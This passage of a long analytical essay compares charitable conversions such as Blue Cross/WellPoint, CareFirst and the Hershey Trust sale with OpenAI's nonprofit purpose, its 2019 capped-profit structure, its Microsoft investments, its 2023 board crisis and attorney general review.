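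Blue Cross wanted to value WellPoint at its share price, which had stayed near $27. Mendoza's department preferred to invite bids. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that in March 1995 a competitor, Blue Shield of California, offered $48 a share, or about $4.8 billion in cash and stock. At that price Blue Cross's 80% stake would have been worth about $3.8 billion instead of $2.2 billion. Some of the difference probably came from savings Blue Shield expected from combining the two businesses. Mendoza favoured the bid, but WellPoint rejected it.

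An auction produces a good price only if bidders believe they can win. To buy Colorado's Blue Cross plan, Anthem first pledged $100 million to charity, then raised its offer to $155 million to match a competitor. But the plan had already agreed to pay Anthem large fees if the plan pulled out of their deal, which deterred other buyers.

The payment must also go to the right recipient. Virginia took $175 million from its Blue Cross plan and put it into the state's general fund to pay down debt. Wisconsin's plan gave $250 million to two medical schools. The public received something in both states, but neither payment went to an independent health foundation.

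One of Mendoza's last disputes with Blue Cross was over the independence of the new foundations. In July 1995 he objected that WellPoint's board would have too much control over them, and Consumers Union warned that they would become "a lobbying and research arm" of Blue Cross. Mendoza made the foundations stay out of politics and loosen their boards' ties to WellPoint. The final plan also required them to reduce their voting stake in WellPoint to under 5% within five years. A health charity with all its money in one insurer gains when that insurer raises premiums, even if its grants help people who cannot afford them.

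### Maryland refuses a sale

By 2002 WellPoint was buying other states' Blue Cross plans. In January of that year CareFirst, which had more than three million members in and around Maryland, applied to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. The parties later raised the price to $1.37 billion, all in cash. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal on 5 March 2003 and gave his reasons in a report for the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003).

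State law barred Larsen from approving the sale unless a public health foundation received CareFirst's fair value. He hired the investment firm Blackstone to estimate that value. One of Blackstone's methods started from the share prices of similar insurers and added a control premium of 20% to 30%. Another estimated CareFirst's future cash flows. In August 2002, Blackstone's four methods together gave a range of $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Share prices then fell, and by February 2003 Blackstone had settled on $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, at least $80 million more than WellPoint's offer.

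Larsen regarded even Blackstone's range as a minimum, because CareFirst had run a poor auction. Its advisers encouraged WellPoint to raise its bid to match that of Trigon, the only other bidder, but never asked Trigon to go higher, although Trigon was willing to. The investment bankers who advised CareFirst's board that the price was fair stood to earn $13 million if the sale went through.

The executives' bonuses were a second ground for refusal. They originally totaled more than $68 million, and WellPoint acknowledged that it would otherwise have paid this money for CareFirst itself. When the bonuses became public in March 2002, the legislature banned any payment to a charity's officers for a sale, except pay for continued work. WellPoint then offered "retention" bonuses equal to the severance pay the executives were giving up. Larsen found that these broke the new law because the executives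 would get them only if the sale happened and would receive normal salaries as well.

Larsen also thought the board had forgotten why CareFirst existed. CareFirst's articles committed it to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense" to subscribers. Yet its managers told the board in 1999 that CareFirst was "not the insurer of last resort" and was leaving unprofitable markets. The chairman testified that he considered CareFirst "not really nonprofit". In neighbouring Pennsylvania, several nonprofit Blue Cross plans were thriving while subsidising cover for children and other people whom many insurers avoided. CareFirst's board had never looked into how they did this. Larsen considered the board's neglect of the mission enough to reject the sale, even if the price had been right.

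WellPoint decided not to appeal (ThinkAdvisor, *WellPoint Gives Up On CareFirst Deal*, 2003). Maryland's legislature gave the state power to replace many of CareFirst's directors (American Medical News, 2004) and banned conversion for five years (American Medical News, 2006).

### New conversion statutes

Before these disputes, most regulators had relied on general charity law, which did not explain how a conversion should work. Larsen wrote that by 2003 a majority of states had passed detailed laws on conversions of nonprofit health organisations, many of them based on a 1998 model from the National Association of Attorneys General. *Structuring Health Insurance Markets* summarises a talk in which Isenberg, by then a lawyer in private practice, described an early survey of hospital laws in 14 states. All 14 required notice to the state, 12 required a public hearing, and 10 required approval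 from the attorney general or another agency. Relias Media's *Despite flood of new state laws on conversions* describes a survey in which about two-thirds of the laws required the nonprofit's value to go to a foundation.

California now requires a health plan to get a state official's approval before it converts and to set aside its fair market value for charity (Justia, *2017 California Code*, 2017). North Carolina's Blue Cross plan lobbied for a law that would have let it convert without paying anything, but legislators eventually passed one that required it to give its full value to a health foundation. A Minnesota statute also requires that nobody has manipulated the assets to make them look less valuable (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes).

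In Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, Consumers Union urged regulators to make a charity show that its original purpose had become impossible or impracticable before it could convert. Courts traditionally apply much the same test in cy pres cases. Blue Cross of California would have struggled to meet that test, since it was highly profitable when it proposed to take WellPoint public.

### What the money can replace

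A conversion replaces a nonprofit insurer's mission with money, so its success depends on what the money can buy. CareFirst and WellPoint had promoted the sale as a windfall for health care in Maryland, and Larsen hired consultants to check this claim. They estimated that a $1 billion foundation would have about $40 million a year to spend. With matching federal money, that could add between 17,000 and 32,000 adults to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people. However, most foundations of this kind avoided paying for insurance and made small grants to clinics and similar services. According to Sullivan, in *Foundation*, the heads of California's two new foundations argued that even $3 billion was very little compared with what was needed.

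Larsen worried that the foundation's money might only repair damage from the sale. CareFirst had already closed one of its HMOs and made members reapply for coverage. Thousands could not get an equivalent policy because they had since fallen ill. If a for-profit CareFirst dropped more such customers, the state might have to spend the foundation's income on insuring them.

Hall and Conover, in a study summarised by the Milbank Memorial Fund, found little sign that Blue Cross conversions had made health care less affordable or accessible across a state, though they considered the evidence imperfect. Doctors and hospitals had suffered most, because the converted plans demanded deep discounts. But many Blue Cross plans already behaved much like their competitors before they converted. If a plan had mostly abandoned its mission, the public lost little when it was sold and gained a new foundation.

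A health foundation can at least pay someone else to treat patients, but money is a much worse substitute when a charity pursues its mission by controlling a company. Suppose a charity owns an AI developer so that it can delay a dangerous product that ordinary shareholders would want to sell. If the charity sold the developer for its full price, it could spend the proceeds on safety research or on campaigning for regulation. But it could no longer delay the product, and the new owner would have little reason to sell that power back.

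A control premium doesn't solve this problem, because it reflects what control is worth to a buyer who wants higher profits. The power to delay a dangerous product might be worth far more to the public than to any buyer, and no auction would show how much. A bill in the Washington State Legislature (2001) described a similar problem with health plans. It treated conversion itself as damage to a charitable trust, since the directors take on a duty to shareholders that can conflict with the original purpose.

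The best argument for selling control is that it is worth little to the public if the charity never uses it. CareFirst's directors had full control of a nonprofit insurer and ran it much like a commercial one. So even if the OpenAI Foundation's stake is fairly valued, its directors might never use their power over the company's board against the company's commercial interests.

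## Hershey, 2002: a charity that controlled a large company

In 2002 the trustees of a Pennsylvania charity tried to sell control of the Hershey company, the largest confectioner in North America, and the state's attorney general stopped them. The attorney general objected because a sale might eliminate jobs in the town of Hershey. Maryland's regulator turned down the CareFirst sale over a low price and a neglected mission, but those were not the main concerns in the Hershey case. Bidders offered well above the market price, and the charity's purpose was to run a school, which it could do without owning a chocolate company.

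### The school and its shares

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, had no children. In 1909 they created a charitable trust to run a boarding school for orphan boys near his factory. In 1918, after Catherine's death, he gave the trust almost everything he owned, including control of the company. The school later opened to girls and to needy children whose parents were alive, and by 2002 it had 1,300 students, according to Education Week (2002).

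In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, the law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008) put the trust's assets at $5.8 billion in 2002, with 57% of that in Hershey shares. The trust owned about 32% of the company but had 77% of the votes, because the company's two classes of shares had different voting rights. The trustee was a local firm, the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also managed the school. Milton Hershey had left the firm's own shares to the trust, so no outside shareholder could replace those directors.

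Federal tax law stops most private foundations from keeping such a large stake in one business, which is why the Kirby Foundation had to give up most of its Alleghany shares. Hershey's trust falls under an exemption that Congress apparently created partly for its benefit.

The trustees wanted to spread the trust's money over many investments so that one company's troubles could not ruin the school. The collapse of Enron and WorldCom had alarmed them. In December 2001, the attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify, though without recommending a sale of the company. The trust deed gave them "full power and authority" to invest and did not require them to keep the Hershey shares.

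### The sale and the injunction

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the planned sale on 25 July 2002. Hershey's chief executive told employees that morning that he disagreed with the plan. Residents held a rally and put up yard signs, one reading "The Hershey Trust—An Oxymoron". Six former trustees publicly opposed the sale. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor in that November's election, also opposed it, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

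On 12 August Fisher petitioned the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in Pennsylvania, to order the trustees to show why a sale should not need the court's approval. He then asked for an injunction to stop them from committing to a buyer in the meantime. His main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former Hershey chief executive, who predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the nearly hundred-year-old one in Hershey. Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on 4 September, the day after the hearing.

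Morgan gave his reasons six days later, in an opinion that President Judge Colins (2002) attached to the appeal court's decision in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. Morgan started from the rule that the general public is the beneficiary of every charitable trust. He concluded that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public interest, even if the deed authorises the decision. The trustees made a strong argument that the public benefits from a charity through its purpose, here educating needy children, and not through jobs at a company whose shares it owns. Morgan replied that he knew of no case that had applied the trustees' rule against an attorney general.

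Morgan also doubted that the trustees had used their discretion properly. In 1999 they had told his court that the trust had more income than the school could ever use, about $750 million of it by then, and had asked to spend some on a research institute, which he refused to allow. Now they wanted to give up control of a profitable company to protect a school that was in no danger. He wondered why they could not sell some shares and keep control, and he noted that Pennsylvania had never required older trusts to diversify. The injunction would only delay a sale that could not be reversed once it was made.

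The trustees appealed, but on 17 September, before the appeal court had ruled, they met to consider the bids. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share. The chairman of the trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at his house. After meeting for ten hours, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

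The next day the Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction by four votes to one. Colins explained that he could overturn it only if Morgan had no "apparently reasonable grounds" for it. He said that whether the attorney general had the power to block an otherwise lawful sale was an important issue, but that he didn't have to decide it. No appeal court ever decided it, because the trustees had already given up the sale.

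Judge Pellegrini dissented and would have ruled against Fisher. In his view, an attorney general could protect the public only by enforcing the founder's wishes, and the deed had left investments to the trustees. He warned that a broader power would let an attorney general join in the decisions of every charity in the state. He thought Fisher should have waited for an actual agreement and then challenged its terms. Morgan had barred the trustees from reaching even an "understanding" with a buyer, so they could not negotiate a deal to bring to the court for approval.

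In October Morgan lifted the injunction, since there was no longer a sale to stop, and ordered the trustees to notify the attorney general of any future sale. He also called for a "reconstituting" of the trust, PLANSPONSOR reported. Ten of the 17 trustees soon left, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale, and four people from central Pennsylvania joined the board. Fisher had claimed in television advertisements that he saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten percentage points.

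On 6 November the governor signed a law that made a future sale much harder. Trustees of Pennsylvania charities must now consider how an investment decision would affect a community that depends on the business involved. If a founder gave a charity control of a publicly traded company, its trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before they sell that control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary either to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss to the trust, or to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose. The need to spread the trust's risk would probably not meet this test.

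### What investors thought control was worth

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the trustees had given up. They carried out an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement that the rest of the market would lead one to expect. From the 100 trading days before the announcement, they estimated how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

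expected return = a + b × market return

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated for Hershey. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. For example, if *a* is zero and *b* is 0.5, Hershey's expected return is 1% on a day when the market rises by 2%. If Hershey rises by 6% that day, the abnormal return is 5%.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
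|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trustees' plan becomes public | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge grants injunction | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row does not quite add up because of rounding.)

The first and last results are almost certainly not due to chance. The jump on 25 July was about 21 times the standard deviation of Hershey's abnormal returns over the previous 100 days. Three competitors also rose unusually that day, but Klick and Sitkoff still found an abnormal return of 22.6% after allowing for those rises. The result for the injunction is weaker. It missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when compared with 600 randomly chosen days in Hershey's history, and the shares recovered much of the loss the next day.

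To express the July jump in dollars, Klick and Sitkoff took 25.5% of Hershey's $10.7 billion market value and concluded that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total. The trust's part of that loss was about $850 million, or 15% of its assets. These estimates are too high because the $10.7 billion uses the closing price on 25 July, which already included the jump. Applying the same return to the previous day's price of $62.50 gives a loss of about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust.

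Even the lower figure is a large sum for a charity to forgo. Klick and Sitkoff accept that they cannot determine why investors valued Hershey more highly when they expected a sale. The trustees may have supervised the managers badly or made them too cautious, or investors may have expected a buyer to overpay. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the trust lost money under all of these explanations, but they warn against assuming that other charities lose as much.

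The $2.7 billion is harder to accept as a loss to society. A buyer who planned to close plants would pay more for Hershey because its wage bill would fall, and the share price would include that saving but not the workers' lost pay. Klick and Sitkoff respond that each of the company's 13,700 workers would have had to value blocking the sale at more than $199,000 to offset the shareholders' loss. That is a useful test of scale, but nobody measured how much the workers or the town valued blocking the sale. August Memmi, a supervisor of the township that includes Hershey, told Florida Trend that without the company "we lose a piece of our community".

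Klick and Sitkoff argue more convincingly that control was a poor way to help the town. If the law had allowed it, the trustees could have sold the company and given the whole gain to the residents, about $67,000 each on the original estimate. Keeping control also didn't protect the jobs for long. In 2007 Hershey, still under the trust's control, announced that it would lay off 1,500 workers and open a factory in Mexico. A buyer might have cut more jobs, or cut them sooner, but Wrigley had at least promised to keep the local factories.

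The school might not have gained much from the sale either. It served no more children at the start of 2005 than it had in 1963, although the trust had grown enormously. Another $700 million would have helped needy children only if the trustees had found a way to spend it on them.

Hershey's trust held the company as an investment, and shares in other companies could have paid for the school just as well. But OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to use its control to influence how the company develops AI. A similar jump in OpenAI's value on news of a sale would therefore not be enough to show that the nonprofit should sell, only how much investors would pay to be free of its control.

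### An elected enforcer with a small staff

Most state attorneys general are elected, and many later run for governor. Evelyn Brody and other scholars warn that an attorney general may ignore a badly run charity because few voters care about it, or may intervene in a well-known one to please voters, regardless of what the charity's purpose requires.

Hershey looks like the second. Fisher's lawyers conceded on appeal that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, and argued only that it did not need to diversify within days or weeks. This was not quite a reversal, since his office had never recommended selling control and he had offered the trustees other ways to diversify. The timing does not prove that he acted for votes, but both candidates for governor took the town's side, and neither had much to gain from speaking for the school's future pupils. The deed gives preference to local children,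 then to others from Pennsylvania, and then to children from the rest of the country, whose parents could not vote in Pennsylvania.

A critic in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* thought a trustee could reasonably have voted for or against the sale, but considered the attorney general's and the courts' handling of the case outrageous.

Neglect is probably the more common problem, because few states have many people overseeing charities. For *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Lott, Boris and colleagues conducted a survey in 2013 and 2014 of the state offices that oversee charities, and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff across 48 states and other jurisdictions. In 31% of the jurisdictions, charity staffing amounted to less than one full-time employee. Just over half had fewer than three, and only 19% had ten or more. Of the 41 attorney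 general's offices that answered, 16 had less than one full-time post.

In the survey, 79% of offices used formal litigation such as injunctions, but more used settlements (88%) and letters to charities (98%). Fundraising abuses were among the most common areas of enforcement for 62% of offices, and charity governance for 36%. In a later analysis of the same survey, the Urban Institute found that staffing was related to the range of enforcement work an office did. But the data do not measure how much enforcement took place or how tough it was, as the Urban Institute acknowledges in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*

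More staff would help with neglect. An attorney general can also bring in outside advisers for a large case, as happened with OpenAI. Neither would have changed the politics in Hershey, where Fisher had enough lawyers to win an injunction in about three weeks.

### If the attorney general doesn't act

Defenders of the attorney general's role can reply that no other public body has the power to do the job. The Hersheys were dead, and the children could not sue as beneficiaries. The school's alumni association tried to sue the trustees, and the Commonwealth Court allowed it. Colins dissented, calling this "a dangerous expansion of standing", according to the later opinion on FindLaw. In December 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the association had no standing. Federal tax officials had little to enforce, because the trust was exempt from the main rules on how much a foundation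 must spend and how much of a business it may own. If Fisher had stayed out, 17 trustees could have sold the company without having to justify the sale to anyone.

That is a good reason for the attorney general to have the power to go to court, but it does not follow that he should use it to protect jobs that the charity's deed never mentioned. In *Holt*, California's attorney general let a college give up osteopathy because he thought the change would not harm the public interest, and Traynor held that this was the wrong test. Fisher also relied on the public interest, though to block a change. In both cases the attorney general put his own view of the public's needs in place of the charity's stated purpose.

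Pellegrini's approach would have kept an enforcer but narrowed his task. Fisher could have waited for the trustees to agree on terms with Wrigley and then asked a judge whether the sale served the school. The court could then have examined an actual price and, if it thought the factories mattered, a written promise about them.

Klick and Sitkoff prefer to look for enforcers with better incentives, such as an independent federal agency or the donors themselves. They support these ideas only tentatively, and note that England's experience with a national charity regulator "has not been entirely happy". By 2008, almost half the states allowed donors to sue. Donors may care more than an attorney general about a charity's purpose, but they can sue only while alive, and Milton Hershey had died in 1945.

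## OpenAI's founding purpose and the transfer of its assets, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders put AI technology itself into their charity's stated purpose, whereas Hershey's trustees could have sold the chocolate company and still run their school. Yet in 2019 the nonprofit moved almost everything it had made into a company with outside investors. From then on, the nonprofit served its purpose mainly by controlling that company.

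### The wording from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The certificate states that OpenAI's "specific purpose" is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also states that the technology will benefit the public, and that OpenAI will "seek to open source" it (publish its code for anyone to use and change) "when applicable". It rules out "the private gain of any person". A separate article "irrevocably" dedicates OpenAI's property to these purposes and bars directors, officers and other private persons from taking any of its income or assets.

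California's attorney general received a copy on 28 August 2017, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Charities had to register within 30 days of first receiving assets. OpenAI first received assets on 7 January 2016, so the form was about a year and a half late.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research.

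On 23 April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate to make this mission its legal purpose, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. The amended certificate still ruled out private gain. But it dropped the open-source commitment, according to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to sue OpenAI.

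Charities also describe their mission each year in a federal tax return, Form 990. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | Mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans openly |
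| 2018 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, and "responsibly deploy" safe AI technology |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with nothing about safety or financial return |

OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" made news in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had appeared in every earlier return, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022. The returns had mentioned "safe AI technology" since 2016, however, and OpenAI removed all of its safety language in 2024. A scholar of nonprofits at The Fletcher School thought the change newsworthy because OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products. The change probably had little legal effect, because the new line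 matches the purpose that OpenAI had put in its certificate four years earlier, which also omitted "safely".

### Which texts bind

The certificate binds the directors, and an attorney general can enforce it, but the directors could also change it. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members elected the board and voted on amendments to the certificate and on any transfer of substantially all the assets. No donor or other outsider had a vote on the 2020 amendment.

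The Charter is a policy that OpenAI can rewrite, but OpenAI gave it some legal force by including it in contracts. One was the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a company through which OpenAI employees held financial interests. It put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles before "any obligation to generate a profit". If OpenAI delayed a product for safety reasons, an employee who had signed the agreement would struggle to sue over the lost income. But the public had not signed it and could not easily sue if OpenAI ignored the Charter.

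A judge may treat the tax returns as evidence of what OpenAI's purpose means, although they do not set that purpose. In the Queen of Angels case, the hospital's statements to the state tax authority counted against it. Not for Private Gain explains that Delaware courts look beyond a certificate only if its wording is ambiguous, while California courts consider outside evidence more readily. The Charter and the tax returns would therefore probably matter more in a California court.

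### What a court could hold the directors to

A judge would find it hard to apply the phrase "benefits all of humanity," because directors could cite it to justify either releasing a powerful model or withholding it. The 2015 wording was easier to apply because it also named an activity.

The newer wording still places some limits on the directors. In the Kirby case, Justice Walsh wrote that directors may not take an action that clearly threatens a charity's goals. Not for Private Gain argued that giving up control of the company would be such an action, because OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". OpenAI can reply that, under its Charter, it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence over how AGI turns out. A court could probably stop the directors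 from leaving AI altogether to fund hospitals, but it is unlikely to tell them how many weeks to test a model.

The open-source promise was weak from the start, because OpenAI only had to "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable", which the certificate did not define. In July 2019, while that promise was still in force, the nonprofit and its new company gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of their models, and agreed not to open-source the model during that year. The directors could have argued that open-sourcing was not "applicable" to a model that helped pay for their research, and a judge might well have accepted that.

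The petition argues more persuasively that money donated before the 2020 amendment, and technology built with that money, must still serve the old purpose. *Holt* supports this in California, while Delaware law is less clear. The petitioners also allege that OpenAI dropped the promise in order to increase profits. But in 2018, before it had any investors, OpenAI had already given safety as a reason to publish less.

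The ban on private gain is the easiest promise to enforce, since a court can trace money and shares. Brockman, who was a director of the nonprofit when it created the company, revealed at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But the ban covers the nonprofit's own income and assets, and Brockman's stake is in the company. To show a breach, an attorney general would have to prove that the nonprofit transferred its assets for less than they were worth, or that insiders received more than their work was worth.

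### The capped-profit company

By 2018 OpenAI's board believed that donations could not pay for the computing power needed for advanced AI. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and the nonprofit would own any returns above the cap. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

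An investor who put $10 million into that first round could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If her share came to $400 million, she would keep all of it.

The nonprofit would therefore get money this way only if the company did extraordinarily well. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Musk's lawsuit, puts the company's overall cap "north of $250 billion", which the company had to reach before the nonprofit received any of the excess. Musk called the cap "illusory", but the nonprofit's interests must have had some value, since it exchanged them in 2025 for its $167 billion holding in the company.

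OpenAI also promised that the mission would come before profit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

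### What left the nonprofit

Until 2019 the nonprofit employed the researchers and owned what they made. Gonzalez Rogers listed among the undisputed facts that it then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed to the for-profit. The for-profit had about 100 staff when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 still shows at least three technical and policy staff working full-time for the nonprofit, so the move may have taken some time.

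Musk's lead lawyer later argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The nonprofit's own operations had become tiny. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, reports two employees, $2.9 million in spending and $21.1 million in net assets. The nonprofit still sponsored research and gave grants, including to journalism projects. Its balance sheet showed no investments, so readers of the return could not learn what its interest in the company was worth.

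OpenAI defends the transfer as a fair exchange. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says the nonprofit received a capped stake of its own, in addition to its right to profits above everyone's caps. The board commissioned an independent valuation, which found that this stake was worth as much as the assets. If so, the transfer changed the form of the nonprofit's charitable property without reducing its value.

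Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the price at the time, as Maryland's insurance commissioner checked CareFirst's. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had reported the 2019 change to his office, but the report it cited was dated 30 November 2020, more than 20 months after the announcement. That would be too late under California's advance-notice rule, though OpenAI might argue that the rule did not apply to a Delaware corporation that kept control of what it transferred.

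A Delaware court reviewing the deal would first ask who had approved it. Three of the nonprofit's eight directors worked for the new company: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. If enough directors with no personal interest approved the transfer with full information, the court would probably apply a less strict test than the "entire fairness" test that the Kirbys had to meet. A low valuation in 2019 would not by itself prove unfairness, since few people then expected OpenAI to become so valuable.

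### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested $13 billion in the for-profit between 2019 and 2023. The January 2026 order gives the terms:

| Date | Investment | Limit on Microsoft's return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

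As OpenAI had predicted in 2019, the caps on investors' returns became smaller multiples of the money invested, but they grew in dollar terms. Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion in total, before any annual increases. With increases of 20% a year, the cap on its 2023 investment would double in about four years. The longer the company took to pay Microsoft back, the less likely the nonprofit was to receive any of the profits on that investment.

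Microsoft also gained commercial influence. Under the 2019 agreement, it built a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and became the only cloud provider for both the nonprofit and the company. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 expanded its rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI denies that Microsoft ever controlled it. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, although it later held an observer's seat for less than a year. Still, the directors would have found it hard to defy a partner that supplied their funding and computing.

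### November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days. Emmett Shear ran OpenAI in between, and its tax return lists his pay as $3,720.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about why the board reversed its decision to fire Altman. The petitioners say the board fired him because he was dishonest about safety processes, withheld financial information and behaved badly towards others. They say people with a financial interest in OpenAI then overturned the decision, forced out directors who cared about the mission and replaced them with "corporate insiders". OpenAI calls it "outrageous" to suggest that employees backed Altman only for money, and points out that it later added independent directors, a whistleblower hotline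 and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

The new board's membership doesn't quite fit the petitioners' account. OpenAI had three directors at the end of 2023, and its tax return classed all three as independent. One of them, Adam D'Angelo, had been on the board that dismissed Altman. However, the tax definition of independence concerns pay and business dealings, so a director who agrees with management on everything can still meet it.

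The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman without anyone's permission, and no court reversed the decision. But the directors could not make the staff stay, and many employees had a financial interest in the company's success. After 2019 the nonprofit had no research team of its own to replace them. If the employees had left, the board would have kept control of a company that could no longer do much.

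The directors may have realised that they had made a mistake. A good charity board should listen if nearly all its staff object to a decision, and keeping the staff together may have served the mission better than keeping Altman out. Even so, OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the for-profit as having "always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit", and that control proved much weaker in practice than on paper. The petitioners had considered the 2019 transfer "technically acceptable" only because the nonprofit kept control. If that control was not real, they lose their main reason for accepting the transfer.

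### Federal tax limits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, recognised OpenAI as tax-exempt in November 2016. An exempt charity may not let insiders take its earnings, and it may benefit other private people only incidentally. The IRS can revoke the exemption of a charity that breaks these rules.

Revocation can hurt the people a charity serves, so federal law also provides a narrower penalty for insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. If Marsh's library paid its chief executive $300,000 for work worth $100,000, she would owe a 25% tax on the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, and would have to repay the excess. If she did not repay it, she would owe another 200% of the excess, or $400,000.

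The test uses values at the time of the transaction, so Brockman's stake could have been reasonable pay when he received it, even though it was later worth $30 billion. In its 2023 return, which Altman signed, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had given any insider an excess benefit.

The petitioners also accuse OpenAI of serving its investors more than the public. They calculate that the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future. OpenAI responds that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also makes money for others, and cites the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns all of its subsidiary, so no outside investors share the profits.

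OpenAI's leaders knew the nonprofit could be accused of running the company for investors. In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new structure, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity that only owns shares in a company is less open to that accusation. But the petitioners cite two federal hospital cases, *St. David's* and *Redlands*, for the rule that a charity must control a venture it shares with private investors. Giving up control might therefore have reduced one tax problem but created another, and removed the main protection for the mission.

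Only the IRS can enforce these federal rules. In 2025, when California's attorney general refused to authorise Musk to sue on the state's behalf, his office left questions about OpenAI's tax status to the IRS. A month later, OpenAI defended that status without citing any IRS ruling on the 2019 structure. The IRS must generally keep its examinations of taxpayers confidential, so the public might not know if it had opened one.

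OpenAI's founders copied the federal ban on insiders taking a charity's earnings into the 2015 certificate of incorporation. State attorneys general can therefore sue to enforce the ban as one of the charity's founding terms, without waiting for the IRS.

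## The attorneys general review OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

By 2024 OpenAI's leaders were planning to replace the structure they had built in 2019, in which a nonprofit controlled the company and caps limited what investors could earn. Two attorneys general could challenge the plan in court: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operated. Both chose to negotiate, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares but left the nonprofit in control.

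### A plan to end nonprofit control

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Bonta's office seems to have started earlier, since the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation.

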